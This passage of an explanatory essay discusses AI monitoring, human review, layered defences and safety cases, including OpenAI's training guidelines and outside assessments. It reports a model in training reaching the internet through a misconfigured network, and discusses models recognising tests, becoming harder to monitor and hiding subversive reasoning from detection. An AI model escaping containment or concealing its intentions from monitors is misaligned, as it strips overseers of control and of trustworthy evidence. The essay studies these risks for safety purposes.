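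The monitor also has to recognise a failure when it happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitoring may therefore be least dependable for the most capable models, which need it most.

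Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to oversee every high-risk use of deep learning, however well the model did in tests, and would put warning labels on other uses. They recognise that reviewers can become a "rubber stamp". Suppose a network misses 5 per cent of pneumonia cases and a doctor misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.5 per cent of cases. If the doctor always agrees with the network, both miss 5 per cent, the same as the network alone.

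A doctor can read the X-ray before she looks at the network's answer. But a loan officer who sees only Dana's score of 0.509 can't judge it without assessing the application from scratch, which removes much of the reason for using the network. Reviewers may need another model to read long records of AI agents' activity, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

### Combining measures in a safety case

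Berghoff and colleagues, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argued that even a minimum level of security requires several measures at different levels, including ordinary IT security and organisational controls. This is because an attacker who adapts might get past any single AI-specific defence published by 2020. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adapted attacks in 2025, and their results give little reason to revise that view.

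Adding layers of defence helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three filters each stop 90 per cent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets through. But an attacker can search for an input that passes all three, and filters trained on similar data may share weaknesses. A fixed limit on the size of payments would not share those weaknesses.

A *safety case* sets out how such measures fit together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition and adds that the argument must be defensible. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

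Dana's bank could write one that doesn't depend on the network. Suppose a separate program limits automatic loans to £1,000 each and 20 a day, and the bank discovers any fraud within 30 days and then stops automatic lending. Even if fraudsters got every loan, they could take at most $20 \times 30 \times £1{,}000 = £600{,}000$. Programmers can check the two limits by ordinary means. The 30-day assumption is weaker, since a patient fraudster might make the first few repayments to avoid suspicion.

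OpenAI wants developers to make a similar argument about training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

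The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds at which such recognition would block progress. According to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the run. These rules make it harder to overlook a bad argument, but they can't supply missing evidence.

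Containment is an important part of the evidence, but it is less secure here than in the bank's case. A credit network can't alter the limit on loans, while a model with strong hacking skills may find a way around its restrictions. Business Today reports that in September 2026 a model in training used a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network to reach the internet. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because he worries that a list of known risks may be incomplete.

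In November 2026 OpenAI engaged four outside organisations to carry out assessments that complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
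- If a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about detection. If a model can subvert its developers without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean record is much weaker evidence that it never tried. Apollo will publish its conclusions and the limits of its methods. OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion.
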